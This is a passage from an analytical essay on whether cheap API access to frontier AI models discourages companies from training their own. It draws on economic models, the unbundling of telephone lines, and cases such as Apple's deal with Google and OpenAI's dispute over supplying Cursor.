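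In the paper's main numerical example, the high fee is 2.5 and the low fee is 0.5. If k is 0.25, then by the paper's formulas the developer earns 2.6 in the first period with the low fee, and 4.5 with the high fee and restricted openness. In the second period it earns 6.4 with the low fee and 4.1 with the high fee, so the low fee is worth more overall. The developer would accept lower earnings in the first period for this later gain even if the customer could never train a model.

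A provider can price one service very low even when it has no rival. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one provider and two competing companies, such as makers of AI legal assistants. Both companies pay the provider to fine-tune its model on their data, then pay again whenever their customers use it. More data makes a better product, but costs the companies more to prepare and the provider more to process. The provider first sets its prices for fine-tuning and usage. The companies then decide how much data to use and, after seeing the quality of each other's products, what to charge.

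When the two companies compete harder on price, they earn less from quality and fine-tune less. The provider responds by charging less for fine-tuning, since better products bring it more revenue from use. Its best price can even be negative, meaning it pays the companies to fine-tune and recovers the money from use. This happens, for example, when the paper's measure of price competition is 1, there is no extra competition on quality, and preparing a given amount of data costs a company twice what it costs the provider to process it (cost coefficients of 2 and 1).

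Qian and colleagues set out to compare public policies. They find that strengthening price competition between the two companies helps consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive, while subsidizing computing helps them only when both are cheap. Stronger competition on quality always helps consumers. As computing gets cheaper, the provider and consumers gain, but the companies that build on the model may earn less.

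Neither economic model lets the customer train its own AI model. Qian and colleagues treat pre-training as too expensive for most companies, and the customer in the model by Xu and colleagues can only change suppliers. The papers show how low prices can arise without deterrence, but can't show whether cheap access stops a capable customer from training.

An extension by Xu and colleagues comes closer, because the competing developer has to pay to enter. The first developer announces its second-period fee in advance and cannot change it. In the numerical example, if entry costs less than about 2.8, the first developer can keep the competitor out with a low fee, because the competitor would not win the customer. Between 2.8 and about 7.0, the first developer does better by restricting openness just enough to make entry unprofitable and then charging the high fee. Above 7.0, the competitor would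 not enter anyway, so the first developer opens its model fully and still charges the high fee. As in the earlier example, the first developer needs a low price only against a rival that could afford to enter.

This result depends on the developer keeping its promise about price, rather than raising the price once the competitor has stayed away. A competitor deciding whether to give up a training programme would therefore have to consider whether a long contract binds the developer to the price or the developer can revise it next month.

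### Evidence that would identify deterrence

The fall in API prices has several possible explanations, so any evidence of deterrence has to come from who gets the low prices and when they end. One could compare two customers that buy the same number of tokens, only one of which has the researchers and chips to train a frontier model. Both would get the same ordinary volume discount, but a seller trying to deter entry would give better terms to the customer that could train a model, and would withdraw them if that customer disbanded its research team.

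Discounts for customers that could train their own models would still leave some doubt about the seller's motive, since a customer with an alternative can bargain harder whatever that motive is. A comparison between customers that want a model for their own use and those that would sell access to it would help. Either kind would stop buying access if it trained its own model, but only the second would compete for the seller's other customers. Larger discounts for that second group would therefore be better evidence of deterrence. So would internal documents that gave deterrence as the reason for the discounts, or a company's decision to cancel a funded training project after receiving an offer of access.

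Low prices that had other causes would follow different patterns. If sellers are competing with one another, prices should fall most where several offer comparable models, and customers unable to train their own should benefit as much as anyone. If falling costs are responsible, sellers' margins should stay about the same. A seller seeking market share would offer low introductory prices and raise them once customers had built products around its model. Google's introductory price for Gemini 3.8 Flash looks more like an attempt to gain market share than an attempt to deter rivals.

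Loyal customers and low fees do not by themselves confirm the account given by Xu and colleagues, who acknowledge that a better model or good marketing could also produce them. They propose giving application teams different amounts of experience with one developer's model, then giving them new tasks with that model and with a competitor's. If experience reduced costs only on the familiar model, it would tie customers to their supplier. If it reduced costs on both, a low introductory price would be a poorer investment.

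### Renting telephone lines

The closest case economists have tested is the telephone network. Regulators in Europe and the United States required established telephone companies to rent their lines to competitors, and had to decide how low the rent should be. A competitor could resell the established company's service, rent a ready-made broadband connection (bitstream access), rent the copper wire to a customer's home and attach its own equipment (local loop unbundling), or build its own lines.

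In a 2001 report to the European Commission, the economist Martin Cave proposed that regulators treat these options as a "ladder of investment". A new company would begin on a low rung, where it could win customers and learn about demand without spending much. It would then invest in more of its own equipment until it no longer needed the established company's network. To make it climb, the regulator would raise the rent on its current rung over time or set a date when it would stop regulating that rent. Cave developed some of these ideas further with Ingo Vogelsang in 2003.

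The opposing view is that cheap rental discourages building. Bourreau, Doğan and Manant (2010), in *A Critical Review of the "Ladder of Investment" Approach*, explain this by a "replacement effect". A company that profits from rented lines loses that profit when it builds its own, so the lost profit is part of the cost of building. Cave himself accepted this, warning that if access was too cheap, "competitive investment will not materialize". According to CERRE (2012), a Brussels research centre, opponents of compulsory access also argued that it made established companies less willing to invest.

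Several studies that Bourreau and colleagues review suggest that rental prices affect how much competitors build. Crandall, Ingraham and Singer found that between 2000 and 2003, competitors' own lines grew faster in American states where rents were higher relative to the cost of building. Waverman and colleagues, using data from 27 European countries for 2002 to 2006, estimated that a 10% cut in the rent for unbundled lines reduced the share of new companies' own lines by 18%. Hazlett and Bazelon found no evidence in the American states that renting led to building. France Telecom, which had to rent out its own lines, helped to fund the review, though Bourreau and colleagues also criticise some of the evidence against the theory that renting leads to building.

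Bacache-Beauvallet, Bourreau and Gaudin (2014), in *Dynamic Entry and Investment in New Infrastructures*, used European Commission data on 15 countries over 17 half-year periods to test whether growth on each rung of the ladder led to growth on the next. They found weak support for a move from bitstream access to unbundled lines, and none for a move from unbundled lines to new networks. The results held when they allowed for competition from cable, the quality of regulation, changes in the rent for unbundled lines and customers' migration between types of access.

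Failing to find a stepping-stone effect does not prove that renting kept new companies from building networks, because they might not have built them anyway. Regulators may also never have tried the ladder as Cave designed it, since many kept several rungs available at once, which let a company stay where it was comfortable. The studies of rents by Waverman and by Crandall and their colleagues are therefore better evidence that renting discouraged building.

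In theory, renting access can either delay or speed up a company's investment in its own network. *Progressive entry and the incentives to invest in alternative infrastructures* (Bourreau and Drouard, 2014) models a new company that gains experience while it rents. This delays building if the prospects for its own network are already good, because the company benefits from renting for a while longer, but speeds up building if they are poor. A low rent can bring investment forward when it helps the company win the customers it needs to learn from.

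### From telephone lines to AI models

Regulators made the telephone companies rent out their lines, whereas laboratories choose to sell access and set the price. Cheap access could still discourage rivals. In *Unbundling the local loop* (2005), Bourreau and Doğan model an established company that sets the rent itself and makes it too low, so that its competitor builds its own network later than would be best for society. In later work, they found that a company free to set its own terms would do this if it expected a rival with its own network to compete more fiercely. Their result has the same logic as Gallini's, though it also assumes a single established company.

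A company that attached equipment to rented telephone lines learned much about running a network and could reuse some of what it had bought. An API customer learns what its own customers want and how to get good results from a model, but it learns little about pre-training. A telephone company could also build its network one town at a time, while a frontier training run requires a very large sum before there is anything to sell. API access is therefore probably less useful as a step toward training a model than renting lines was as a step toward building a network.

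Telephone companies that built fibre networks also got a better product, since fibre is faster than copper. *Unbundling the Incumbent and Deployment of High-Speed Internet* (Bourreau, Grzybowski and Hasbi, 2019) shows in theory that more competition on an old network encourages investment in a new one only if the new technology is good enough. An outsider is unlikely to train a first model that is much better than the one it could rent, and its model would go out of date much sooner than a cable.

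Some differences work in the other direction. A customer may be able to use a model's outputs to train another model, whereas renting a telephone line doesn't enable anyone to copy it. API customers can also usually choose between suppliers, so one laboratory cannot control the terms of access as a local telephone company could.

The estimates from telephone markets also concern companies that sold connections, all of which had some reason to want their own lines. These estimates may help predict how would-be sellers of models behave, but not how the many API customers that never considered training a model behave.

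## What companies with access to frontier models have done

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and over the next two years several other organisations trained similar models. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities in late 2022, examines who they were and what held others back. It includes detailed case studies of GPT-3 and eight other models, based on public documents, Cottier's own estimates, and interviews or emails with about 30 experts. Around 17 of those experts had experience developing large language models.

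### The models that followed GPT-3

Cottier counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text, used all its parameters for every token, and took at least 10²³ operations to train. The example frontier run for 2026 given earlier is 5,000 times larger than that threshold. He found nine such models from before May 2022, when Meta published OPT-175B, a deliberate replica of GPT-3. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind trained four of the nine: Gopher, Chinchilla, LaMDA and PaLM. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan and Inspur's Yuan 1.0 came from China. The others were HyperCLOVA from the South Korean company Naver, Jurassic-1-Jumbo from AI21 Labs, and Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and NVIDIA.

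Of these companies, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Naver all ran search engines that a language model might improve or threaten, while AI21 and Inspur offered their models through their own APIs. Most of the companies therefore differed from ordinary users choosing between renting a model and training one, which fits the earlier distinction between users and would-be sellers.

The main obstacle for everyone else was computing power. Cottier estimated that computing for a typical project cost 16 times as much as salaries, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81. The second obstacle was expertise. A developer with about $10 million to spend on computing needed roughly four people who had two years' experience between them of training models with at least a billion parameters. A developer with only $2 million could make so few mistakes that it would need staff and hardware found only at the top three to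 seven laboratories. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had made a publicly known GPT-3-like model on its own.

Meta replicated GPT-3 after the cost of doing so had fallen substantially. Cottier put the computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, at $49 million, and the computing for OPT-175B, Meta's replica, at $6 million. His 90% intervals were wide ($15 million to $130 million for GPT-3), but they do not overlap. Better chips explain part of the fall, and developers had published more of their methods and software. Access to GPT-3 had been sold throughout, so the timing of Meta's replica fits the falling cost of training better than any change in access.

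Cottier does not list the price of API access among the main obstacles to training a model. This is weak evidence against the claim that cheap access discourages training, because he studied organisations that had trained a model or tried to. A company that dropped its plans after seeing OpenAI's prices would have left no model for him to study, so his work cannot show how many companies chose to use an API instead.

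The history of GPT-3 suggests that selling access can encourage competitors. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the factors that sped up similar projects, ahead of donated computing and free software for large-scale training. Interest in GPT-3 surged when API customers began to post demonstrations on Twitter, some time after OpenAI had published the paper. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, but they hadn't realized that such a large language model would be so useful. Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 brought their own work forward by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He could not tell how much of this came from the demonstrations and how much from the paper or inside knowledge.

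### Training because access was restricted

Some developers trained their own models because they disliked the access available to existing ones. In the paper on OPT-175B, Meta's researchers complained that restricted access had limited the study of how and why large language models work. BigScience, an international research collaboration, made a similar complaint when it released BLOOM, an open-weight model about as large as GPT-3. It wrote that only a few industrial laboratories could fully use large language models, while universities, non-profits and smaller companies struggled to create or study them. EleutherAI had begun trying to train its own model in 2020 for similar reasons.

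Cheaper tokens would have done little for these developers. Cottier estimates that 150 million words of GPT-3 output cost about $4,000 through the API. At that price, the $6 million Meta spent on computing for OPT-175B would have bought 225 billion words, far more than anyone needed for research on the model's behaviour. Meta instead got a copy of the weights that it could inspect and share, which OpenAI did not sell at any price. The value of control, K, was high enough to make the API bill irrelevant to Meta's decision.

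EleutherAI and BigScience also paid little of the cost. The cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI free computing because it wanted to test its hardware and learn what customers would need for training. French research agencies gave BigScience €3 million for time on a public supercomputer. Even with CoreWeave's help, EleutherAI did not reach its goal. In February 2022 it released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

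After OPT-175B and BLOOM were released, researchers who wanted to study the internals of a large language model no longer had to train one. Cottier thought that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get the weights of OPT-175B if Meta approved their requests, and anyone could download BLOOM. For researchers studying model internals, open weights were a much closer substitute for training than an API had been.

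### Training with privileged access

Microsoft had licensed GPT-3 and was a major investor in OpenAI, so it had better access to the model than almost anyone when it trained Megatron-Turing NLG. It has since trained its own MAI models. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and also trains its own Nova models.

These two companies are poor guides to what a bank or a hospital group would do. Both sell cloud computing and access to other developers' models, so having their own model gives them another product and a stronger negotiating position with suppliers. They also own large numbers of AI chips, so they avoid the rental prices that other outside actors pay.

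Good access to another company's models can delay independent training or make it smaller without stopping it, and counting which companies have trained a model doesn't capture these effects. Microsoft could put OpenAI's models into its products while its own researchers worked on something else. If OpenAI had refused to license GPT-3, Microsoft might have started a larger programme sooner.

### Apple's agreement with Google

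Apple could have paid for frontier training. It took in $143.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 27 December 2025 (Apple, 2026). Yet in November 2025 Bloomberg reported that Apple was close to a deal to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a version of Gemini, Google's family of frontier models. This version had 1.2 trillion parameters, far more than Apple's own models. Apple intended to use it as a stopgap until its own systems were ready, according to Babu's summary for Reuters.

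Apple and Google confirmed a multi-year agreement on 12 January 2026. In a joint statement on Google's website (Google, 2026), they explained that Apple had decided, after careful evaluation, that Google's technology was "the most capable foundation" for Apple's next models. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026), so the $1 billion remains unconfirmed. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, told investors later that month that Apple would also continue some work independently, according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains How Gemini-Powered Siri Will Work* (2026).

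When Apple made its deal with Google, its own models were the weaker option. It had planned to launch an improved version of its voice assistant, Siri, in 2025 but postponed it. Fortune (2026) reported that many observers saw the deal as an admission that Apple had struggled to develop its own models. Apple's later tests give some idea of the gap, with graders preferring the main server model from the collaboration on 64.7% of text prompts and the 2025 model on 8.7%. Apple ran these tests itself, but it had no obvious reason to make its earlier model look bad.

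What Apple bought is less clear than the January statement suggests. In June 2026 Apple announced five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". It had greatly scaled up its pre-training, using the type of AI chip that Google designs and rents out. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, told reporters Apple had trained four of the models on proprietary data and refined them using outputs from Gemini. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said Apple used none of the models that Google provides to its customers. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) concluded that Google's contribution was distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

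That conclusion may go too far. The January statement said that Apple would base its models on Gemini, and the June announcement said that all five began from "a common initial foundation" without explaining where that foundation came from. Subramanya's remark about Gemini's outputs covered only four of the models. The fifth and most capable runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud, and he described its quality as similar to Google's frontier models. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Financial Times report that the deal was a cloud-computing contract rather than a licence.

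The distinction affects how far the case supports the claim. Apple bought a substitute for training if it mainly rented a finished model, but it bought the means to train if it mainly rented chips and used Gemini's outputs to improve models it had pre-trained itself. It probably did some of both, so it would be wrong to list Apple among companies that have given up pre-training.

The reported fee of $1 billion a year allows a rough check on whether training its own frontier model would have saved Apple money. The earlier estimate for a final run, experiments and staff was about $1.8 billion. Even if the model cost nothing to run, Apple would need almost two years of avoided fees to recover that sum. Siri handles 1.5 billion requests a day, according to Apple figures in Search Engine Journal's *Apple Selects Google's Gemini For New AI-Powered Siri*. If a quarter of them went to a large model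 on a server and used 1,000 tokens each, Apple would spend about $0.4 billion a year on running the model, at the earlier cost of $3 per million tokens. If Google's fee had covered that as well, Apple would save only $0.6 billion a year by leaving and would need three years to recover its $1.8 billion, much longer than frontier models now stay current.

Renting therefore made sense on cost alone, but the low price may not have been decisive. Apple had a late product and no model good enough to run it, so it might well have paid Google $2 billion a year, which would still have been less than 2% of its revenue in a single quarter. Price seems to have mattered more in the choice of supplier. According to Search Engine Journal, Bloomberg reported that Apple picked Google over Anthropic largely on financial terms.

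If no laboratory had been willing to deal with Apple, it would presumably have kept using its own models and spent more on improving them. It had the money, a research team and a product it had already promised to customers. Apple is therefore more likely than most companies to be a case where access to a frontier model displaced some independent frontier training. But the evidence points to the availability of a much better model as the main cause, with its low price secondary. If Apple does treat Gemini as a stopgap, the agreement may also turn out to have postponed Apple's own frontier model, as renting a telephone line could postpone a company's building its own network.

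Google might have offered Apple good terms partly to keep it from becoming a competitor. A discount meant to discourage a customer from training its own models would be most likely in a private contract with a large, capable customer like Apple. But Google had other reasons to want the deal, including a place for Gemini on more than two billion Apple devices and its existing agreement to be the default search engine on them. Separating these motives would require knowing the deal's terms and the terms Google offers to similar customers that have no research team.

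### Character.AI and the start-ups that stopped

Character.AI, a start-up whose users chat with simulated celebrities and other characters, gave two different reasons within two months for moving away from its own models. The reason in its announcement of 2 August 2024, reproduced on Willison's blog (2024), is close to the substitution claim. The company said that when it began, it had to pre-train models to have a product at all. Many more pre-trained models had since become available, so it saw an advantage in using other developers' models alongside its own, which would leave more resources for post-training and for the product.

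In October Character.AI's interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, blamed the cost, telling the Financial Times that training frontier models had become "insanely expensive" and was hard to finance on even a very large start-up's budget. Lazzaro (2024), in *Big AI thins out the competition as startups quit the race*, reports that the company had raised $150 million the year before. By the rough estimate given earlier, a final training run the size of OpenAI's o1 would cost $56 million, more than a third of that sum, not counting experiments or salaries.

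Character.AI had also lost many of the people who could have trained its models. In August Google bought a licence to its technology and hired both founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with about 30 of its researchers. Capital Brief says the deal took 20% of the staff and left the company with enough money to operate for 18 months. Futurism values the deal at $2.7 billion. VentureBeat quotes the company as planning to keep the option of using its own language models or external ones, but by October the company had decided to stop building its own.

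Access, cost and the loss of staff all discouraged independent training, so the change can't be attributed to any one of them. By 2025 Character.AI relied on open-source models, according to Futurism's account of a Wired interview, so the substitute for training was not necessarily an API. The developers of those models had paid for pre-training, and Character.AI only had to adapt and run them.

Without outside models, Character.AI would have had to keep pre-training or close. It could perhaps have afforded a modest model good enough for conversation, but Perella's comments suggest it could not have stayed at the frontier for long. Outside models probably kept it in business as an application company, but they may have left the world with one fewer developer of mid-sized models, a smaller loss than that of a frontier laboratory.

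In 2024, Microsoft made a similar deal with Inflection, and Amazon made similar deals with Adept and Covariant. What remained of Adept also stopped developing models, while Covariant planned to continue. Critics argued that such deals let large companies avoid the antitrust scrutiny of a full acquisition, and the FTC was examining Amazon's deal with Adept.

These deals could remove a potential competitor whatever the price of API access, because hiring an outsider's founders and researchers takes away its ability to develop its own technology. The seller Gallini describes only reduces the outsider's incentive to do so. Lazzaro cites a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked investors in the company's $6.6 billion funding round not to back rivals such as Anthropic and xAI. If they complied, rivals would have more trouble financing training, even with API prices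 unchanged.

Lazzaro wrote in January 2024 that businesses that had never been AI developers were no longer making their own models, because doing so took so many resources and using a developer's API was so much easier. This is a journalist's judgement, not a survey finding, and it doesn't separate the two causes. Most of these businesses would have built something smaller and more specialised than a frontier model anyway.

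### Rising training costs and cheaper access

Training frontier models became more expensive during the same years that a given level of capability became cheaper to access through an API. A company could stop training for either reason, so its decision to stop is not enough to identify the cause.

Recall that training pays when K + P > C, where K is the value of control, P the API bill and C the cost of training and running an equivalent model. Suppose that control is worth $5 million to a company. At first its API bill would be $20 million and its own model would cost $15 million, so it trains. Later the bill falls to $12 million, the cost of training rises to $24 million, and it stops. The table shows what it would have done if only one of these had changed:

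| API bill (P) | Cost of its own model (C) | K + P | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $15 million | $25 million | Train |
| $12 million | $15 million | $17 million | Train |
| $20 million | $24 million | $25 million | Train |
| $12 million | $24 million | $17 million | Rent |

Neither change was enough on its own, but a larger change in either would have been. The company would have stopped training its own model at the old API price if the cost of training had reached $30 million, or at the old cost of training if its API bill had fallen to $8 million. In all three cases, the company would make the same announcement that it will now use someone else's model.

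The price of access matters even less when a company has a limited budget. A company that can raise only $20 million cannot spend $24 million on training, however much it would save on its API bill. Perella's remark about financing describes this situation. The company has to stop training whatever access costs, and cheap access only determines whether it has a good product afterward.

For companies that want the newest models, rising training costs are a more likely reason not to train their own than falling API prices. Gundlach and colleagues found that running those models also became more expensive. Falling prices better explain the choice for companies that needed only an older level of capability, although the cost of training a model at that level also fell, as it did between GPT-3 and OPT-175B.

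### Evidence that could separate the causes

Asking companies directly would help only somewhat, because the reasons they give can depend on the occasion. Character.AI emphasized the opportunity when it announced a new direction, but its chief executive later emphasized the expense. A more useful survey would ask companies with enough money and staff to train models whether they would start a training project if API prices tripled, or if the cost of training halved. Their answers would be hypothetical, but they would separate the effects of the two changes.

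The effect of API prices would be harder to measure statistically than the effect of telephone line rents was. Economists studying telephone lines could compare states and countries with different rents, but a laboratory's list prices vary much less from place to place, and few companies can train frontier models. API prices and training costs also both depend on the price of chips, which makes their effects harder to separate.

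China offers one comparison, since leading American laboratories do not sell access there. Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu AI and other Chinese companies have trained general-purpose models, which is consistent with lack of access encouraging training. But China also has a very large home market, many AI researchers and government support for the industry, any of which could have produced several developers even if American models had been available there.

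A sudden loss of access would be a better test, because companies could no longer rent the model but the cost of training one would stay the same. If customers with enough money and staff then began pre-training frontier models, access had probably been keeping them from doing so. If they switched to another laboratory or adapted an open-weight model, the lost access had not been the main reason they didn't train their own.

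## Suppliers that cut off or compete with their customers

A customer that might lose access to a model has some reason to train its own even while access is cheap. Suppose a software company can rent either of two equally good models for $10 million a year. At first, neither supplier can charge much more than the other. The company picks one, and its engineers write instructions for it, connect it to their tools and test the product until it works reliably. If switching would now cost $4 million, the supplier can collect up to $4 million more than its competitor would charge before the company would save money by leaving.

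A supplier can worsen its terms once a customer depends on it, a problem economists call hold-up. Prompts, project rules, tools, tests, memory and agent workflows are among the things that can tie programmers to one supplier, according to *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026). In the model by Xu and colleagues, similar ties allow a developer that charged a low introductory price to recover what it gave up.

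A supplier that cannot raise its price can still limit how the customer uses the model, withhold the newest version or withdraw access. It can also start selling its own product to the customer's customers. A price rise benefits the supplier only if the customer keeps buying. Withdrawing access gives up revenue, so the supplier needs some other motive, such as fear that the customer will copy the model.

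Customers that expect a supplier to cut them off or compete with them can design their products to depend less on any one model, negotiate a long contract, keep a second supplier ready or own a model. Only owning a model could add to independent frontier training.

### Adding the risk to the comparison

Training pays when K + P > C, where K is the value of control, P the API bill and C the cost of an own model. To include unreliable supply, let q be the yearly probability of losing access, T the number of years the company will need the model, and L the loss if access ends. L covers rebuilding the product, losing customers in the meantime and any extra cost of a replacement. The probability of keeping access throughout is (1 − q)ᵀ, so training pays when

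K + P + L × [1 − (1 − q)ᵀ] > C.

K now covers only the other benefits of control, such as privacy, so that reliability isn't counted twice.

Suppose an application company has revenue of $2 billion a year, the figure the investor Tunguz reported for the coding tool Cursor in April 2026, and expects to use 100 trillion tokens over two years. At the illustrative prices used earlier ($10 per million tokens for access, $3 to run its own model and $1 billion to develop it), renting costs $1 billion and training costs $1.3 billion. If K is zero, losing access would cost the company $300 million and the risk of losing it is 10% each year, then the chance of losing access within the two years is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and the expected loss is $57 million. Renting is still cheaper by $243 million.

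| Yearly risk of losing access | Risk over two years | Expected loss if L is $300 million | L at which training breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.75% | $29 million | $3.1 billion |
| 10% | 19% | $57 million | $1.6 billion |
| 30% | 51% | $153 million | $0.6 billion |

At a 10% risk, then, training would be worthwhile only if the company stood to lose about 80% of a year's revenue. A company with one supplier and no substitute could lose that much, and if the loss would bankrupt it, it might reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid it. But it would still depend on its supplier until its own model was ready, and afterwards it would depend on whoever rented it the chips.

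### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor, a coding tool made by the start-up Anysphere, lets programmers choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, wanted a coding product to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, according to Fortune (2026). In June, SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares, Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. The purchase closed on 14 August.

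Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end the contract under which it supplied Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed to shut off access on 12 November, after the longest notice period the contract allowed. Cursor would keep the existing models until then but would not receive new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

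OpenAI explained that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It wrote that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated those terms. SpaceX now owned both Twitter and xAI. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI added that more capable models made it more accountable for how customers used them.

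Programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts and paying the standard API price. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* lists many features that would not have worked this way, including autocomplete, cloud agents and Cursor's command-line tool. OpenAI also recommended an extension that runs Codex, its own coding agent, inside Cursor.

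Cursor had little legal protection. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, points out that the European Union's rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who leave a supplier, but not those whose supplier stops serving them.

On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date (Clubic, *OpenAI fait volte-face*). SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build at the end of the month. On 2 December, the companies announced a new agreement under which Grok Build offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement strengthened protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both teams had made it possible (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). Neither company disclosed the financial terms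 (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to make OpenAI a customer of its data centres. Anthropic reportedly already pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. If that is right, Anthropic and SpaceX would each lose something by cutting the other off, which may protect them better than a contract clause.

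Competition may also have influenced the original decision. The research firm IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal made access to models a means of competing and strengthened Codex. However, OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years and kept supplying it after Codex became a competitor. It withdrew access only when Cursor's owner changed, which fits its stated concern about Musk's companies but would also fit a wish not to help a rival laboratory.

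SpaceX and Cursor were already training a model together when the threat arose, so it could not have prompted them to start. SpaceX said in June that the training had been under way for some months, and they released Grok 4.5 in July. If anything, Cursor's ties to a frontier developer put its access at risk. Any customer that prepares to compete by training its own model may similarly increase q during the years when it still needs to rent one.

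The dispute also did not test the effect of a sudden loss of access, because OpenAI never cut off access to the existing models and Cursor's new owner already had a frontier programme.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

Anthropic had reduced another coding tool's access more abruptly the year before. In June 2025 Varun Mohan, then chief executive of Windsurf, said Anthropic had given the company less than five days' notice before cutting nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3 family of models. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners.

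Windsurf had to look for capacity from other companies that sold access to Claude, and asked some users to supply their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's purchase then fell through. Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues, the start-up Cognition bought the rest of the company, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

Windsurf got a few days' notice and Cursor got two and a half months, so the notice period in the contract matters a great deal. In both cases, a laboratory that competed with the supplier was buying the customer or had just bought it. A hospital group or a bank is unlikely to be in that position, so its yearly risk of losing access is probably far lower than a coding tool's. Two well-known cases are too few to estimate that risk, especially since the press would be unlikely to report a small customer losing its account.

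### Claude Code and the price of a subscription

A supplier can damage a customer's business without cutting it off. Anthropic sells models to Cursor and also sells its own coding agent, Claude Code, to the programmers Cursor serves. The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2* reports Cursor's estimate that a Claude Code subscriber paying $200 a month could use about $5,000 worth of computing.

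That figure may be unreliable because Cursor competes with Claude Code and cannot see Anthropic's costs, and The Decoder reports it second-hand without explaining the method. Cursor knows what it pays for tokens, so it may have valued a subscriber's use at API prices. If so, Anthropic's cost would be lower, perhaps $1,500 at the ratio of $3 to $10 used in the example above. The estimate also describes what a heavy user could consume rather than what the average subscriber consumes. If one subscriber in twenty costs $1,500 a month to serve and the others cost $50, the average cost is $122.50, and Anthropic makes money on $200 subscriptions overall.

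Even if Anthropic is making money, Cursor would have trouble matching its subscription. Cursor would have to buy the same tokens for a heavy user, and a 30% discount from API prices would only bring that bill down to $3,500. It could spread the cost over its lighter users, as Anthropic does, but heavy users gain the most from a generous flat fee and may be the first customers it attracts. The Decoder reports that Cursor was losing money on consumer subscriptions and depended on its business contracts.

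Telephone regulators faced the same problem when established companies rented lines to competitors while also selling connections to households. They call it a margin squeeze when the gap between the rent and the retail price is too small for an efficient competitor to survive. In coding, the model supplier sells users a cheap subscription, while a competing application company pays the supplier by the token. Low subscription prices can therefore give the application company more reason to have its own model.

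With its own model, Cursor would pay only the running cost, c, instead of the API price, p. It would save the difference on every token, whereas protection against a cut-off is useful only if the cut-off happens. But Cursor needs a model only for writing code, and it has trained its own specialised models instead of a general one.

### Models that only some customers can buy

Developers do not sell all their models' capabilities to every customer. In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is very good at finding and repairing software vulnerabilities, and offered it to a few selected companies. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.5-Cyber, reportedly a similar model, through a programme called Daybreak. In *Cut Off*, the policy commentator Leicht expects such restrictions to spread. He argues that developers will fear misuse and copying and have too few chips to serve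 everyone, and that the US government will want a say in who gets access.

Later releases partly supported his view. Tunguz wrote that Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 only through Project Glasswing, its programme for trusted companies, and that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. A US export order in June also interrupted access to Anthropic's Fable model outside the country for about three weeks. Tunguz treats Cursor's cut-off on 12 November as a fact, so his post should be read with some caution. Access to Astra has also widened since its launch, and Grok Build is among the products that offer it.

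A company that is refused a model faces the same choice as if APIs did not exist, so training pays when V + K > C, where V is the value of the capability. The refusal removes the substitute for training but does not lower the cost, and laboratories usually withhold their newest models, which are the hardest to match. If the laboratory releases the model to everyone within a few months, as Leicht expects, a company that started training when it was refused would probably finish too late to benefit.

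Restricted access is therefore more likely to affect long-term plans. A company that expects to receive every new model six months after its competitors would see the delay as a disadvantage of renting that falling prices would not remove. Yet even Leicht doubts that medium-sized countries could solve the problem today by building their own frontier systems. He suggests they offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access. A company that broke its promise would then lose the power supply to an expensive data centre.

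### Rules against building a competitor

Customers can also lose access because of how they use a model's outputs. OpenAI's terms of use forbid using its outputs to develop competing models, and in 2025 Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using its services to build a competing product or train a competing model. Engadget reports in *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* that Musk admitted xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to train its own, in breach of such terms.

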